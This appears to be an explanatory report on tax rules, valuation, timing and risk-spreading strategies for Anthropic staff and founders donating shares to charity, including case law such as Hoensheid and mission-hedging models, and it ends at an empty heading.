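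ThinkAdvisor's *May an individual take a deduction for charitable contributions to private foundations* (2024) explains that quotes from brokers aren't enough to qualify shares given to a private foundation for a market-value deduction. In *John C. Todd, et ux. v. Commissioner* (2002), the U.S. Tax Court denied a couple this deduction. They had claimed $553,847 for shares that cost them $33,338, so they lost at least $520,000 of the deduction. An Anthropic employee who gave shares to a private foundation before the listing would probably have had the same problem, even if many marketplaces were quoting a price.

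The table gives the usual treatment of shares that the donor has held for more than a year.

| Shares on the day of the gift | Public charity or donor-advised fund | Private foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a private company | Appraised value | Cost basis |
| Listed but locked up | Appraised value, usually after a discount | Probably cost basis |
| Listed and free to trade | Market price | Market price |

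Before a company goes public, a donor who wants a deduction has a strong reason to choose a donor-advised fund over a foundation. That's a bit unfortunate for grantees, because only foundations must pay out a minimum amount each year.

### Income limits and the 2026 changes

Each year, donors can deduct gifts only up to a percentage of their adjusted gross income (roughly, total income before most deductions). The limit is 30% for appreciated shares given to a public charity, 20% for appreciated shares given to a private foundation, and 60% for cash given to a public charity. Donors can carry any excess forward for up to five years, then lose whatever is unused.

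These limits matter most to people whose shares are worth many times their income, such as Anthropic's largest donors. If the roughly $280 million that each co-founder raised in the listing were their whole income for 2026, they could deduct about $84 million of donated shares that year. The shares each founder has promised are worth about $17 billion on average, or 200 times that limit. A founder who gave them all at once would avoid capital gains tax on them but would get no deduction for most of them.

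Congress also slightly reduced the tax benefit of large gifts from 2026. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, donors who itemise cannot deduct the first 0.5% of adjusted gross income they give each year. Someone with an adjusted gross income of $4 million cannot deduct the first $20,000 of gifts. People in the top federal bracket (37%) now save only about 35 cents of federal tax for each dollar they deduct. Because the 0.5% floor applies every year, it mildly favours one large gift over several smaller ones spread across years.

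### Appraisals and locked-up shares

A donor of private shares needs a qualified appraisal to deduct more than $10,000, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What appraisal requirements may be required* (2024). Without one, the IRS may refuse the deduction even if it agrees with the claimed value. For deductions above $500,000, the donor must attach the full appraisal to the tax return. The valuation date can't be more than 60 days before the gift.

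A charity that sells appraised property within three years of receiving it has to report the sale to the IRS within 125 days, so the IRS can easily spot an appraisal far above the sale price.

Anthropic shares still under the lockup may not count as publicly traded for tax purposes. The regulations exclude shares with restrictions that materially affect their value to the donor or prevent them from trading freely, and a lockup probably does both. *Tips of the Trade*, an article for lawyers on gifts to foundations, warns that the foundation must be free to sell the shares for as long as it holds them.

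A donor who can give locked shares to a donor-advised fund will therefore probably need an appraisal, and the appraiser will normally discount the shares' value because of the restriction. The donor usually deducts the discounted value, according to Johnson & Wales University's *Rev. Rul. 77-287*, a summary of the IRS's 1977 ruling on restricted shares. With the 18% discount from the earlier put-option example, locked shares worth $1 million before the discount would bring a deduction of about $820,000, regardless of how much the charity eventually gets for them.

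The ordinary limits on insiders' trading are less of a problem. Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 201848005* reproduces a 2018 decision about two insiders who had given listed shares to their own foundation. The insiders could trade only under plans written in advance and within the volume limits that securities rules set for insiders. The IRS decided that the shares still traded freely and qualified for a deduction at market value. But the foundation could have sold the whole gift at once within those limits, so a much larger block might get a different answer. Other taxpayers can't cite the ruling as precedent.

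### Options, restricted stock units and owned shares

Aspiriant, a wealth manager, points out in its brochure *Planning for What's Next at Anthropic* that the forms of equity Anthropic's staff hold can have very different tax consequences. Staff can easily give away only shares they already own, because companies rarely let them transfer options or unvested units.

When a company delivers a share under a restricted stock unit, the employee owes income tax on the share's full value, which becomes its cost basis. Many private companies delay delivery until they go public, so an employee may owe tax on several years of units at once.

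Suppose an engineer received a share this way at the listing price of $83. They owe income tax on $83 whether or not they donate the share. By 24 November it was worth $81.91, so there was no gain, and donating it would avoid no capital gains tax. Leaving aside the lockup and the company's match, the engineer would do slightly better by selling the share, claiming the $1.09 loss and giving cash.

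The two main kinds of employee stock options are nonqualified and incentive options. An employee who exercises a nonqualified option pays income tax on the gap between the share's value and the exercise price, and the cost basis becomes the share's value that day. Exercising an incentive stock option usually creates no ordinary income tax, though the alternative minimum tax may apply, and the basis stays at the exercise price. Giving away those shares within a year of exercise or two years of the option's grant usually creates taxable pay.

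The tax case for donating shares is strongest for founders and for early employees who exercised options when the stock was worth very little. Someone who joined in 2025 and was paid in restricted stock units may have almost no capital gain to avoid tax on. But if those units vest when the company lists, the income raises the limit on what they can deduct that year, so it can still be a good time for a large gift.

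### Hoensheid v. Commissioner

A donor who waits until a sale is nearly complete can lose these benefits. The best-known recent example is the U.S. Tax Court case *Estate of Scott M. Hoensheid v. Commissioner* (2023). Hoensheid and two of his brothers each owned a third of a Michigan company. In April 2015 they signed a non-binding letter of intent to sell it to a private equity firm for $107 million. Hoensheid wanted to put about $3.5 million of his shares into a donor-advised fund at Fidelity Charitable before the sale, partly to avoid capital gains tax.

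Hoensheid's tax lawyer recommended finishing the paperwork well before anyone signed the final sale agreement. Hoensheid preferred to wait, because if the sale collapsed after the gift, his brothers would own more of the company than he did. On 1 June he told the lawyer that he didn't want to transfer the stock until they were "99% sure we are closing".

He decided on 1,380 shares on 9 July. The next day the company paid $6.1 million in staff bonuses connected to the sale. Fidelity Charitable received the stock certificate by email on 13 July, the sale closed on 15 July, and $2.94 million in cash went into the Hoensheids' giving account.

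On their tax return, Hoensheid and his wife reported no gain on the donated shares and deducted $3.28 million. They dated the gift to 11 June, when his brothers had agreed that he could transfer some stock. The court dated it to 13 July, because until then he could still have kept the shares.

The couple gave the shares away too late to avoid the tax. Under the assignment-of-income rule, a person who already has a fixed right to some income can't escape tax on it by giving the right to someone else. With shares, a court asks whether the sale was practically certain when the donor gave them away. Fidelity Charitable had no obligation to sell, which counted in the couple's favour. But the company had already started paying out its cash, which the owners were unlikely to do if they thought the deal might fail. The only substantial change to the contract after the gift concerned health insurance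 for two of the brothers.

The couple therefore owed tax on the gain in shares they no longer owned. They could still have deducted the gift if they'd had a proper appraisal. Hoensheid had a quote from a national accounting firm, but he used the investment banker who had handled the sale, who charged nothing extra. The banker did valuations only occasionally and didn't meet the legal standard for an appraiser. His report also used the wrong gift date and valued the shares at $340,545 more than Fidelity Charitable received for them. The court disallowed the entire deduction but imposed no penalty, because the couple had reasonably relied on their lawyer's view of the deadline.

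None of this affected the charity, which kept the $2.94 million.

### Gifts just before a tender offer

Donors can give shares shortly before a sale and still win in court. In *Dickinson v. Commissioner*, the finance chief of a private company gave shares to Fidelity Charitable several times, and each time the company bought them back soon afterwards. TaxProf Blog's *Lesson from the Tax Court* (2020) says the Dickinsons got a double tax benefit because they were careful about the form of the gifts. In Hoensheid's case, the U.S. Tax Court explained that Dickinson's case was different because the company would not have bought his shares without the gifts, so he had no sale proceeds to give away.

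A tender offer like Anthropic's in February 2026 falls between the two cases. An employee who gives shares before deciding whether to sell is probably safe, because such an offer doesn't oblige anyone to sell, so the charity can decide for itself whether to tender them. An employee who has tendered the shares and can no longer withdraw them is probably too late. The cases give no exact cut-off between those points, so the safest time to give the shares is before the offer opens.

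In *Ferguson v. Commissioner* (1999), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against donors who gave shares after investors had tendered more than half of the company in a takeover. The buyer was then going to complete a merger that would turn the remaining shares into cash. No such merger follows an employee tender, so donors face less tax risk there. The secondary sale in a listing is riskier. A co-founder who had signed a binding agreement to sell shares at $83 could hardly have avoided tax on the gain by donating those shares the night before the sale.

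Ordinary sales on Nasdaq are simpler, provided the donor doesn't arrange them in advance. If a donor gives freely traded shares and the fund sells them a week later, the shares normally had no agreed buyer or price on the day of the gift.

### When a foundation has to sell

Under the excess-business-holdings rule, a US private foundation and its insiders, such as major donors and their families, may together own at most 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that exceeds the limit because of a gift normally has five years to sell the excess, and the IRS can grant another five for unusually large gifts. A foundation that misses the deadline owes a tax of 10% of the excess holding, and a further 200% if it still doesn't sell.

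Congress extended the rule to donor-advised funds in 2006. It will almost never affect an ordinary employee's account, because a foundation or fund complies if it and any related foundations hold no more than 2% of the company's votes and value. At Anthropic, 2% of the outstanding shares is roughly 280 million shares, worth about $25 billion. The founders have promised an average of about 190 million shares each. A founder could probably put all of those into one foundation and stay under 2%, but two founders who shared a foundation might exceed it.

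Above 2%, voting power matters a lot, because a founder whose stock carries extra votes can use up the 20% allowance while owning only a small part of the company. A private foundation also couldn't keep a 26% stake in a company it controlled, although a public charity could. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, so the rule's effect on it depends on which kind of charity it is.

The rule does little to protect grantees from a fall in price. A stock can lose most of its value in the five years allowed for selling, and a foundation under the limit never has to sell.

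### Election campaigns

Shares given to a US charity can no longer fund election campaigns, because charities may not support or oppose candidates. The IRS also allows no deduction for gifts to candidates or political groups. Public charities can still fund research on AI policy and do limited lobbying.

A donor who thinks influencing the next Congress would do more for AI safety than funding more research has to keep some shares out of charity. Giving appreciated stock to a political organisation counts as a sale, so the donor will also owe tax on the gain.

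### A $1 million gift from a Californian

Suppose a California donor has $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing several years ago and $4 million of other income this year. If they sell the shares, they pay 20% in federal capital gains tax, 3.8% in federal tax on investment income and 13.3% in state income tax. That comes to 37.1%, or $371,000.

The table compares selling first with giving the shares to a donor-advised fund. It assumes the shares are listed and free to trade, and it leaves out California's own deduction, which would help in both cases.

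| | Sell, then give the cash | Give the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax on the gain | $371,000 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $629,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Federal deduction after the 0.5% floor | $604,000 | $980,000 |
| Federal tax saved at 35% | $211,000 | $343,000 |

Giving the shares gets the charity $371,000 more and saves the donor another $132,000. The donor could instead have sold the shares and kept $629,000, so the net cost of the $1 million gift is about $286,000.

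A gift to a private foundation would now work nearly as well, but the donor could deduct only about $800,000 in the first year and would have to carry the rest forward. Before the listing, the donor could have deducted almost nothing for such a gift.

To get these savings, the donor has to give up the shares for good. A pledge earns no deduction, and even a promissory note doesn't count until the donor pays it. The donor also has to give the shares before any sale of them is practically certain, which favors people who give early.

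After the gift, the charity bears the price risk. If shares worth $1 million when donated lose half their value before the fund sells them, the account ends up with $500,000, but the donor still deducts $1 million. The deduction is also $1 million if the shares double in value and the account ends up with $2 million.

The tax saving partly protects the charity against a fall in the share price. Suppose a donor must choose between selling unrestricted shares today and donating what is left after tax, or giving locked shares that the fund can't sell for six months. The charity does worse with the locked shares only if their price falls by more than 37%. On the assumptions in the earlier lockup example, the chance of that is nearly one in four. With Anthropic's three-for-one match, the price would have to fall by about 84%. The chance of that is well below 1% under the same formula, though real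 share prices crash more often than the formula implies.

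## The case for selling early and spreading the risk

A financial adviser would probably tell an Anthropic employee to sell much of their stock when the lockup ends and buy a broad mix of investments. Donors have an extra reason to follow that advice, because the groups they fund have salaries to pay and can't wait years for a share price to recover.

### What usually happens to a single share

Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, measured the returns on 29,754 US shares between 1926 and 2025, following each one for as long as it traded. The median share lost 6.9% over its life. The mean return was more than 30,000%, because a few shares made very large gains. About 59% of companies left their shareholders with less than Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) would have. Just 46 companies produced half of the wealth that shares created beyond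 what the bills would have paid. In an earlier version of the study, which ran to 2016, the most common lifetime return (rounded to the nearest 5%) was a loss of 100%.

Compounding alone can produce much of the gap between the mean and the median. If a share price moves randomly with constant volatility, as in the earlier put-option example, then:

**median value = mean value × e^(−σ²T/2)**

Here σ is the annual volatility and T is the number of years. Suppose a share has 70% volatility and an expected return of 10% a year. After five years, its mean value is 1.61 times the starting price, but its median value is 0.47 times. The holder has about a two-in-three chance of losing money. At 40% volatility, the median is 1.08 times the starting price.

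Bessembinder's median gives a tiny company the same weight as a giant one, so it probably makes Anthropic look riskier than it is. Newly listed companies are a closer comparison. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) covers 9,253 US listings from 1980 to 2024. Investors who bought at the first day's closing price and held for up to three years earned 19% on average, about 20 percentage points less than the market. But technology companies with sales above $100 million a year, a group that would include Anthropic, beat the market by 13.7 points.

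They did so whether or not they were profitable, which matters here because Anthropic is hard to classify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It also reported a loss of about $80 billion, which came from revaluing notes as its stock rose.

So average returns give a donor little reason to sell Anthropic shares. However, the 13.7-point figure leaves out companies that listed in 1999 and 2000, during the internet bubble. An earlier edition of the tables, Ritter (2025), *Initial Public Offerings*, shows that those companies lost 53% on average over the three years after listing. Leaving them out makes sense for describing ordinary times, but a donor with AI shares can't rule out a similar bubble now.

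The spread of results is a better argument for selling. Of 3,876 companies that listed between 1975 and 2020 with sales of at least $100 million, about 24% lost more than half their value within three years and about 20% more than doubled. Over five years, 28.5% lost more than half. A safety group that relies on shares in one such company should plan for a roughly one-in-four chance of losing more than half their value.

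Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI Can Rewrite History for Megacap IPOs* (2026) reported that shares in the very largest listings usually slump in the first year, but that this year's listings may be too big for the comparison to hold. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), possible causes of the slump include the small number of shares available at first and sales by early investors when lockups end.

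### A cause's second billion

AI safety donors normally fund the most promising projects first. If the field's budget suddenly doubled, some of the new money would go to weaker projects, or to good ones that couldn't find qualified staff for a year or two. So the second billion dollars would probably do less good than the first.

Suppose each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, and donors hold $1 billion of shares that are equally likely to double or halve. The expected value of the shares is $1.25 billion, 25% more than donors would get by selling today. But doubling would add only as much good as halving would remove, so holding the shares is no better for the cause than selling them. Under these assumptions, holding is better only if the expected gain is above 25%.

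A single engineer might object that their $100,000 hardly changes the field's budget, so they can ignore all this and go for the highest expected value. That would be right if their gift were unrelated to everyone else's. But many other donors hold the same stock. When the engineer's shares double, so do their colleagues', and the extra money arrives when the field is already rich. When the shares halve, the engineer has less to give just as grantees need it most. (This changes if AI shares do best in the situations where safety work most needs money, which is the idea behind mission-correlated investing.)

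The engineer also depends on Anthropic for their salary. Aspiriant warns that risk builds quickly when someone's pay, future equity and investments all rely on one company. Aspiriant is a wealth manager with an interest in attracting clients, but the point is sound. In a slump that halves the share price, the engineer could also lose their job and their unvested stock. They might then need the shares they had intended to give, and a voluntary pledge doesn't stop them from keeping those shares.

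### Selling in stages

The simplest way to reduce the risk is to sell a fixed part of the holding at regular intervals. Suppose an employee has 10,000 shares worth $90 each and sells 2,500 of them every three months, starting now. If the price on the four dates is $90, $70, $50 and $40, they get $625,000. Selling everything immediately would have brought $900,000, and waiting until the last date would have brought $400,000. If the price instead goes $90, $120, $150 and $180, they get $1.35 million, compared with $900,000 for selling immediately and $1.8 million for waiting.

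Selling in stages doesn't give a better average result than selling at once unless the shares have a positive expected return. It mainly protects people from selling everything on one terrible day, and it may help someone who would otherwise never sell. But much of the holding stays at risk for months. Early employees also owe tax on the gain, at a rate that can reach about 37% in California.

Staff often have inside information, which limits when they can sell. A US securities rule, 10b5-1, lets them write a plan in advance that fixes the dates, amounts or prices of their sales. They must have no inside information when they adopt the plan. Ordinary employees must then wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and directors and officers at least 90. After that, their broker can sell even when the company's trading window is closed.

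Anthropic has considered making such plans compulsory for all staff, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. That would be very unusual. *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, by 董, cites a law firm's finding that only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through these plans. Anthropic had not made a final decision by late July.

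Employees on a compulsory plan would lose the freedom to react to events, but grantees might benefit. A donor on such a plan can tell them roughly when the cash will arrive, and can't easily postpone the sale just because the price looks low that week.

### Puts and collars

Protective puts, which set a minimum selling price, are very expensive for Anthropic shares. On 24 November, a trader bought almost 11,000 put contracts that guaranteed $75 a share until mid-December, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). The puts cost $6.85 a share when the stock traded at about $77, so about three weeks of protection cost nearly 9% of the share's value.

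Longer puts cost less per day but more in total. Option prices that day implied a volatility of 96% a year. At that volatility, protecting a $100 share for six months would cost about $25 by the formula from the lockup example, although six-month options may well imply lower volatility than shorter ones.

In a collar, the holder buys a put and pays for it by selling a call, which gives someone else the right to buy the share at a higher fixed price. The holder gives up any gain above that price. With a $90 share, a put at $75 and a call at $110, the holder can lose at most $15 (about 17%) and gain at most $20 (about 22%), ignoring the price of both options.

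| Share price when the options expire | Value without the collar | Value with the collar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | $40 | $75 |
| $75 | $75 | $75 |
| $90 | $90 | $90 |
| $110 | $110 | $110 |
| $180 | $180 | $110 |

With six months to run, 70% volatility and 4% interest, the same formula prices the put at about $9 and the call at about $12, so the holder would get a little cash for setting up the collar. In real markets, puts that protect against a large fall often cost more than the formula implies, so the two prices might roughly cancel out.

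Options trading on 24 November suggests something similar. Another trader paid about $7.30 a share for $85 calls expiring in mid-January. A holder could have paid for the $75 puts in full by selling those calls, though the puts would expire a month earlier and the calls would cap the gain at about 10%.

Hedging also creates tax problems. If a collar leaves the holder with almost no risk, the IRS can treat it as a sale and tax the gain at once. The $75 to $110 range is probably wide enough to avoid this. Buying a put on shares held for less than a year can also restart the one-year wait to deduct their full market value.

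A donor who gives away collared shares keeps the options. The charity has no protection, and the donor still owes the call's buyer any rise above $110 on shares they no longer own. Closing the collar before making the gift is safer.

### Prepaid forwards and exchange funds

In a prepaid forward, a bank pays the holder most of the shares' value in cash up front, and the holder agrees to deliver shares, or their value in cash, on a later date. The number of shares depends on the price that day.

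Suppose someone has 100,000 shares at $90, and the contract runs for two years with the same limits as the collar. If the bank charges 6% a year, it might pay about $6.7 million upfront, which is the present value of $75 a share and 74% of what the shares are worth today. If the price ends at $50, the holder delivers all 100,000 shares and owes nothing more. If it ends at $100, they deliver 75,000 shares and keep 25,000. In either case, they have had the $6.7 million to spend since the first day.

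That could pay for two years of grants before a founder owes any capital gains tax on shares that cost them very little, provided the contract meets the IRS's conditions. The founder pays the bank's interest and fees, gives up gains above $110, and still owes the tax when they deliver the shares. Donated cash also wouldn't earn Anthropic's match.

In an exchange fund, investors with large holdings in different companies put their shares into one pool, and each gets a stake in it. They normally owe no tax when they join. After seven years they can leave with a mixture of shares, which keeps the cost basis of the shares they put in. To meet the tax rules, the fund usually holds at least 20% of its assets in property or similar assets. An exchange fund could suit a founder's personal savings, but seven years is too long for a safety group that needs money in 2027. The pool may also contain a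 lot of other technology stock.

### Selling after the gift

A charity pays no tax on its gain, so a donor-advised fund can spread its risk for little more than trading costs. An early employee who sells their own shares to buy an index fund has to pay tax on the gain first.

The tax cost is therefore a decent reason for an employee, but not for the charity, to hold shares with a low cost basis. An employee who intends to donate some shares and sell others should usually donate those with the lowest basis, if they have held them for over a year. They can then sell those with the highest basis to diversify their own savings. The gift is irrevocable, however, so the donor can't use that money if they lose their job.

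### Who can use each tool

| Tool | Who can use it | When cash is available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged sales | Anyone with unrestricted shares | Over several months |
| Preset trading plan | Staff, directors and founders | After the waiting period and the lockup |
| Put or collar | Outside investors now; staff only if their lockup and company policy allow it | Usually only when the holder sells or the put pays out |
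| Prepaid forward | Holders with millions of dollars of stock, under the same restrictions | At once |
| Exchange fund | Wealthy holders with unrestricted shares that the fund wants | After about seven years |
| Sale in a donor-advised fund | Anyone who can transfer shares to one | Within days of the sale |

Anthropic's staff may not be able to hedge. Lockup agreements usually ban options, swaps and similar contracts on locked shares, and many listed companies forbid their staff to hedge even after the lockup ends. It isn't clear whether Anthropic does. Listed US companies have to attach their insider-trading policy to their annual report and disclose their hedging rules in the proxy statement they send to shareholders, so Anthropic's rules should become public in 2027. Until then, the safer assumption is that hedging is banned unless the company says otherwise.

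This is frustrating for a donor who wants protection now, because an outside investor could have bought a put on the morning of 24 November. Almost 500,000 Anthropic options contracts had traded by noon that day.

For employees, hedging with options on other AI companies can't replace selling their shares. It wouldn't have helped on 24 November, when Anthropic fell as much as 13% while most large technology companies with AI businesses rose. It would work better in a fall across the whole industry.

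### Manifund's proposed swap

Before the listing, the charity Manifund, which runs a platform for funding projects, suggested a way to turn locked shares into immediate grants. In Manifund's (2025) example, an employee, Alice, donates $25,000 of Anthropic stock, and the company's match brings the gift to $100,000. An outside donor, Dave, puts in $100,000 of cash. They swap the stock for the cash inside Manifund's accounts. Alice can now recommend a $100,000 grant to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, while Dave waits for a chance to sell the shares. If the shares rise fivefold by 2028, he can direct $500,000 to charities of his choice.

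Alice gives up the gain, but Manifund argues that she may still own plenty of Anthropic stock, so the grant works as a hedge. If the company does well, safety groups will have many other donors, and her $500,000 would matter less. Dave gets a stake in a company whose shares he otherwise couldn't easily buy.

The swap would have been costly for Alice in hindsight. Shares worth $100,000 at the March 2025 funding-round price were worth nearly $1.5 million at the $83 listing price. Dave would have decided where to give that money.

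How much the swap helps the cause also depends on what Dave would have done otherwise. Manifund describes him as someone who already earns money to donate each year. If he would have given his $100,000 to a safety group anyway, the swap only changes which donor chooses today's grant and which chooses the later one. Safety groups as a whole get no more cash in 2025, and they carry the same risk. The swap increases funding now only if Dave would have saved the money or given it to another cause.

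Apparently nobody had completed such a deal by April 2025, when Manifund noted that Anthropic was not very interested and was arranging something else with donor-advised funds. It is unclear whether anyone has since. Anthropic's cooperation was probably essential, because its warning about unapproved transfers also covered "any interest in Anthropic stock", according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). A contract that passed the gains to an outsider could easily have counted as such an interest.

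Since the listing, Dave can buy Anthropic shares on Nasdaq, so he has little reason left to take part in a swap. A swap could still help an employee whose shares are locked until spring, but the lockup might forbid it, and Dave would probably want a discount for waiting.

### What early sellers missed

An obvious objection to selling early is that anyone who sold Anthropic shares in March 2025 missed a 24-fold rise in the headline valuation and a 15-fold rise in the share price. No plausible benefit from diversification makes up for that.

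Selling early was still a reasonable decision given what the donor knew in March 2025. Nobody can reliably pick in advance the few dozen companies that create most of the stock market's wealth, though Anthropic may turn out to be one of them. A donor also doesn't have to sell everything at once. Someone who sold 50,000 shares in March 2025 and another 50,000 at the listing would have raised $4.4 million. If the price had fallen 80% instead, they would have raised about $337,000, three times as much as someone who sold nothing until the end.

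The rise would also be much harder to repeat. Another 24-fold increase would value Anthropic at about $36 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. The past gain is therefore a poor guide to what a donor would miss by selling at today's price.

Many employees who refused to sell in February have done very well. They may believe they know more than the market, but they can't legally trade on important facts that the public doesn't have. The rest of their optimism is a matter of judgment, and people who chose to work at Anthropic were probably optimistic about it from the start.

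Another objection is that many donors selling at once would lower the price for everyone else. With about 3 billion shares promised to charity, each 1% fall in the price does take roughly $2.5 billion off their total value. But a temporary dip only hurts donors who sell during it, and by the earlier estimate, selling all the pledged and matched shares over three months would make up about 15% of daily trading. Donors could reduce the effect further by selling more slowly. The pledged and matched shares are only about 5% of the company, and if selling that much would make the price collapse, grantees shouldn't have been relying on that price.

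Sales can also make investors suspect that insiders have doubts. Newsquawk's *Anthropic considers letting shareholders sell in IPO, reports The Information* says investors could read such sales as orderly risk reduction or as a sign of weak conviction. A preset plan reduces this suspicion because the seller chose the dates months earlier. Sales by a donor-advised fund should worry investors even less, since the charity running the fund has no inside information and often sells all donated stock as a matter of routine.

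The listing offers a little evidence on this. Investors knew that all seven co-founders were selling shares at $83, and the stock still opened at $111.50. It fell below $83 within a week, for reasons that were unclear at the time, but the founders had already sold those shares.

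## The case for holding AI shares

A donor might keep AI shares for either of two independent reasons. The shares may be underpriced because investors underestimate how fast AI will advance. Even if they are fairly priced, they may rise most when AI becomes powerful and dangerous, which is when safety work most needs money.

### Are AI shares too cheap?

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought discussed the case for AI shares being underpriced in its 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times, and that the market doesn't seem to have priced this in. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion, so a tenfold rise would make it worth $15 trillion. A hundredfold rise would make it worth $150 trillion, more than the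 world now produces in a year. A hundredfold return would therefore require either a vastly bigger world economy or a company that is still small.

Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are one indicator of how much growth investors expect. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. The economist Basil Halperin, interviewed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), uses the rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates. If investors believed the AI companies' boldest growth forecasts, real rates would be near 10%. They have risen three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but are still far below that level.

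So Forethought is probably right that markets don't expect explosive growth, but that doesn't mean the markets are wrong. Their reaction to new models is also hard to interpret. Halperin cited a study by Andrews and Farboodi that found long-term Treasury yields fell around major releases, as if the models had disappointed investors. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero once releases of open models were included.

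Even a donor who correctly predicts explosive growth could lose money on AI shares. Halperin thinks competition could leave Anthropic and OpenAI "kind of like Uber and Lyft", with plenty of revenue but modest profits. Higher interest rates also reduce what future profits are worth today, which matters a lot for a company whose value lies mostly in the distant future. A dollar of profit ten years from now is worth 61 cents today at a 5% discount rate and 39 cents at 10%, so profits would have to be about 59% higher to make up the difference.

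Anthropic's staff were reluctant to sell in the February tender. Some may have held on for tax reasons, but their reluctance is still good evidence that they thought the shares were too cheap. It is much weaker evidence that they were right. The price has risen a lot since then, but it could still be too high today, because buyers now know about the growth the staff were betting on.

### How much to hold if the shares are cheap

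Suppose a share costs $100. Investors as a group think it has a 5% chance of rising tenfold and will otherwise fall to about $53, which makes $100 a fair price. A donor thinks the chance of the tenfold rise is 15%. If the donor is right, the share is worth $195 on average, nearly twice its price.

Now suppose all of a cause's money is in this share, and each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good. Keeping every share would do only as much good as having $82 in cash for each one, so selling them all at $100 would be better. Ignoring tax, the best choice is to keep about 22% of the shares and sell the rest.

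 The tenfold rise still fails to happen 85% of the time, and the cause then loses almost half its budget.

The calculation changes if the donor provides only a small part of the cause's funding, or if the cause needs money much more when the share price rises.

### Roth Tran's model

In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2017) asked how much a foundation should invest in a company whose business it opposes. Some foundations sell such shares on principle, while others ignore the conflict and invest for the best return. Roth Tran proposed "mission hedging", which means holding more of the company than an ordinary investor would.

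In the model, a foundation wants to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking. After it chooses its investments, an unexpected event changes both the amount of smoking and the value of those investments. The foundation then spends all its money on reducing smoking. If its campaign persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit, each dollar helps more people when more people smoke. Tobacco shares may also do well then, so they would bring in money when it does the most good.

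Roth Tran worked out what happens when the foundation moves a little money from another investment into the company's shares. For each dollar moved, the change in expected good is:

**gain = Cov(V, r₁ − r₂) + E[V] × E[r₁ − r₂]**

V is the good that one extra dollar does, r₁ is the return on the company's shares, and r₂ is the return on the other investment. E means the average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the shares tend to beat the other investment when V is high. If both investments have the same expected return, only the covariance matters.

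V, the value of an extra dollar to the foundation, depends on the foundation's wealth as well as on how bad the problem is. The more shares the foundation buys, the more money it has when they do well, and the less an extra dollar adds then. Each purchase therefore lowers the covariance between V and the shares' returns. The foundation should keep buying only while the link between the shares and the need for money outweighs this added risk.

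The basic model assumes that holding the shares doesn't make the harm worse. Roth Tran cites an estimate that green investors would need to account for at least 20% of the investment in a polluting company to push it to clean up by avoiding it. Almost no foundation comes near that, but the Anthropic shares set aside or promised for charity come to nearly 18% of the company, so these donors as a group may have more influence than the model allows for.

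The strategy suits only foundations with a narrow mission. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that it is "a specific strategy for specific foundations", and that a university with broad goals could still reasonably sell its oil shares.

### An example with two futures

Suppose a donor has $10 million of AI shares. AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly over the next two years. The shares will be worth $16 million if it advances quickly and $4 million if it advances slowly, so on average they earn nothing. The donor provides a small part of the field's funding, so their gifts don't change how much good a dollar does.

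In the first two rows of the table, each $1 million does three units of good if AI advances quickly and one unit if it advances slowly. The last two rows reverse those values.

| | AI advances quickly | AI advances slowly | Average good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold, money matters more if AI is fast | $16m × 3 = 48 | $4m × 1 = 4 | 26 |
| Sell, money matters more if AI is fast | $10m × 3 = 30 | $10m × 1 = 10 | 20 |
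| Hold, money matters more if AI is slow | $16m × 1 = 16 | $4m × 3 = 12 | 14 |
| Sell, money matters more if AI is slow | $10m × 1 = 10 | $10m × 3 = 30 | 20 |

For the same shares with the same average return, holding does 30% more good than selling when the share price and the need for money rise together, and 30% less when they move in opposite directions.

If these shares were the cause's entire budget, the donor would also have to allow for diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good within a given future. Holding all the shares then beats selling them all only if a doubling does at least 1.95 times as much good when AI advances quickly as when it doesn't.

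In *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*, Hillebrandt (2018) extended the idea from foundations to other donors and even to careers. In the paper's climate example, a $1 million endowment can earn $50,000 from a diversified portfolio whether warming is mild or severe. Fossil fuel shares would earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. Each $1,000 spent on climate work produces 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 years if it is severe.

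With equal odds, the fossil fuel shares earn 30% less on average than the diversified portfolio but produce 3,050 years of healthy life instead of 2,750. This result depends heavily on the tenfold gap in what a dollar achieves. If the gap were less than fourfold, the diversified portfolio would do more good.

Hillebrandt thinks the strategy might work for AI, especially if AI advances gradually. If it advances very suddenly, donors may have no time to sell their shares and fund anything useful.

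Money can be most useful when things are going badly or when they are going well. Jonathan Harris, who founded the Total Portfolio Project to advise altruistic investors, covers both cases in *Mission correlation, more than just hedging*. Mission hedging makes good futures a bit worse and bad futures a lot better. Mission leveraging means holding assets that pay off when things are going well, for cases where money also does the most good then. A donor might do this if they expect a safety technique to become worth funding only after an early success. Mission leveraging raises the average amount of good but makes bad futures worse.

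### How good a hedge are AI shares?

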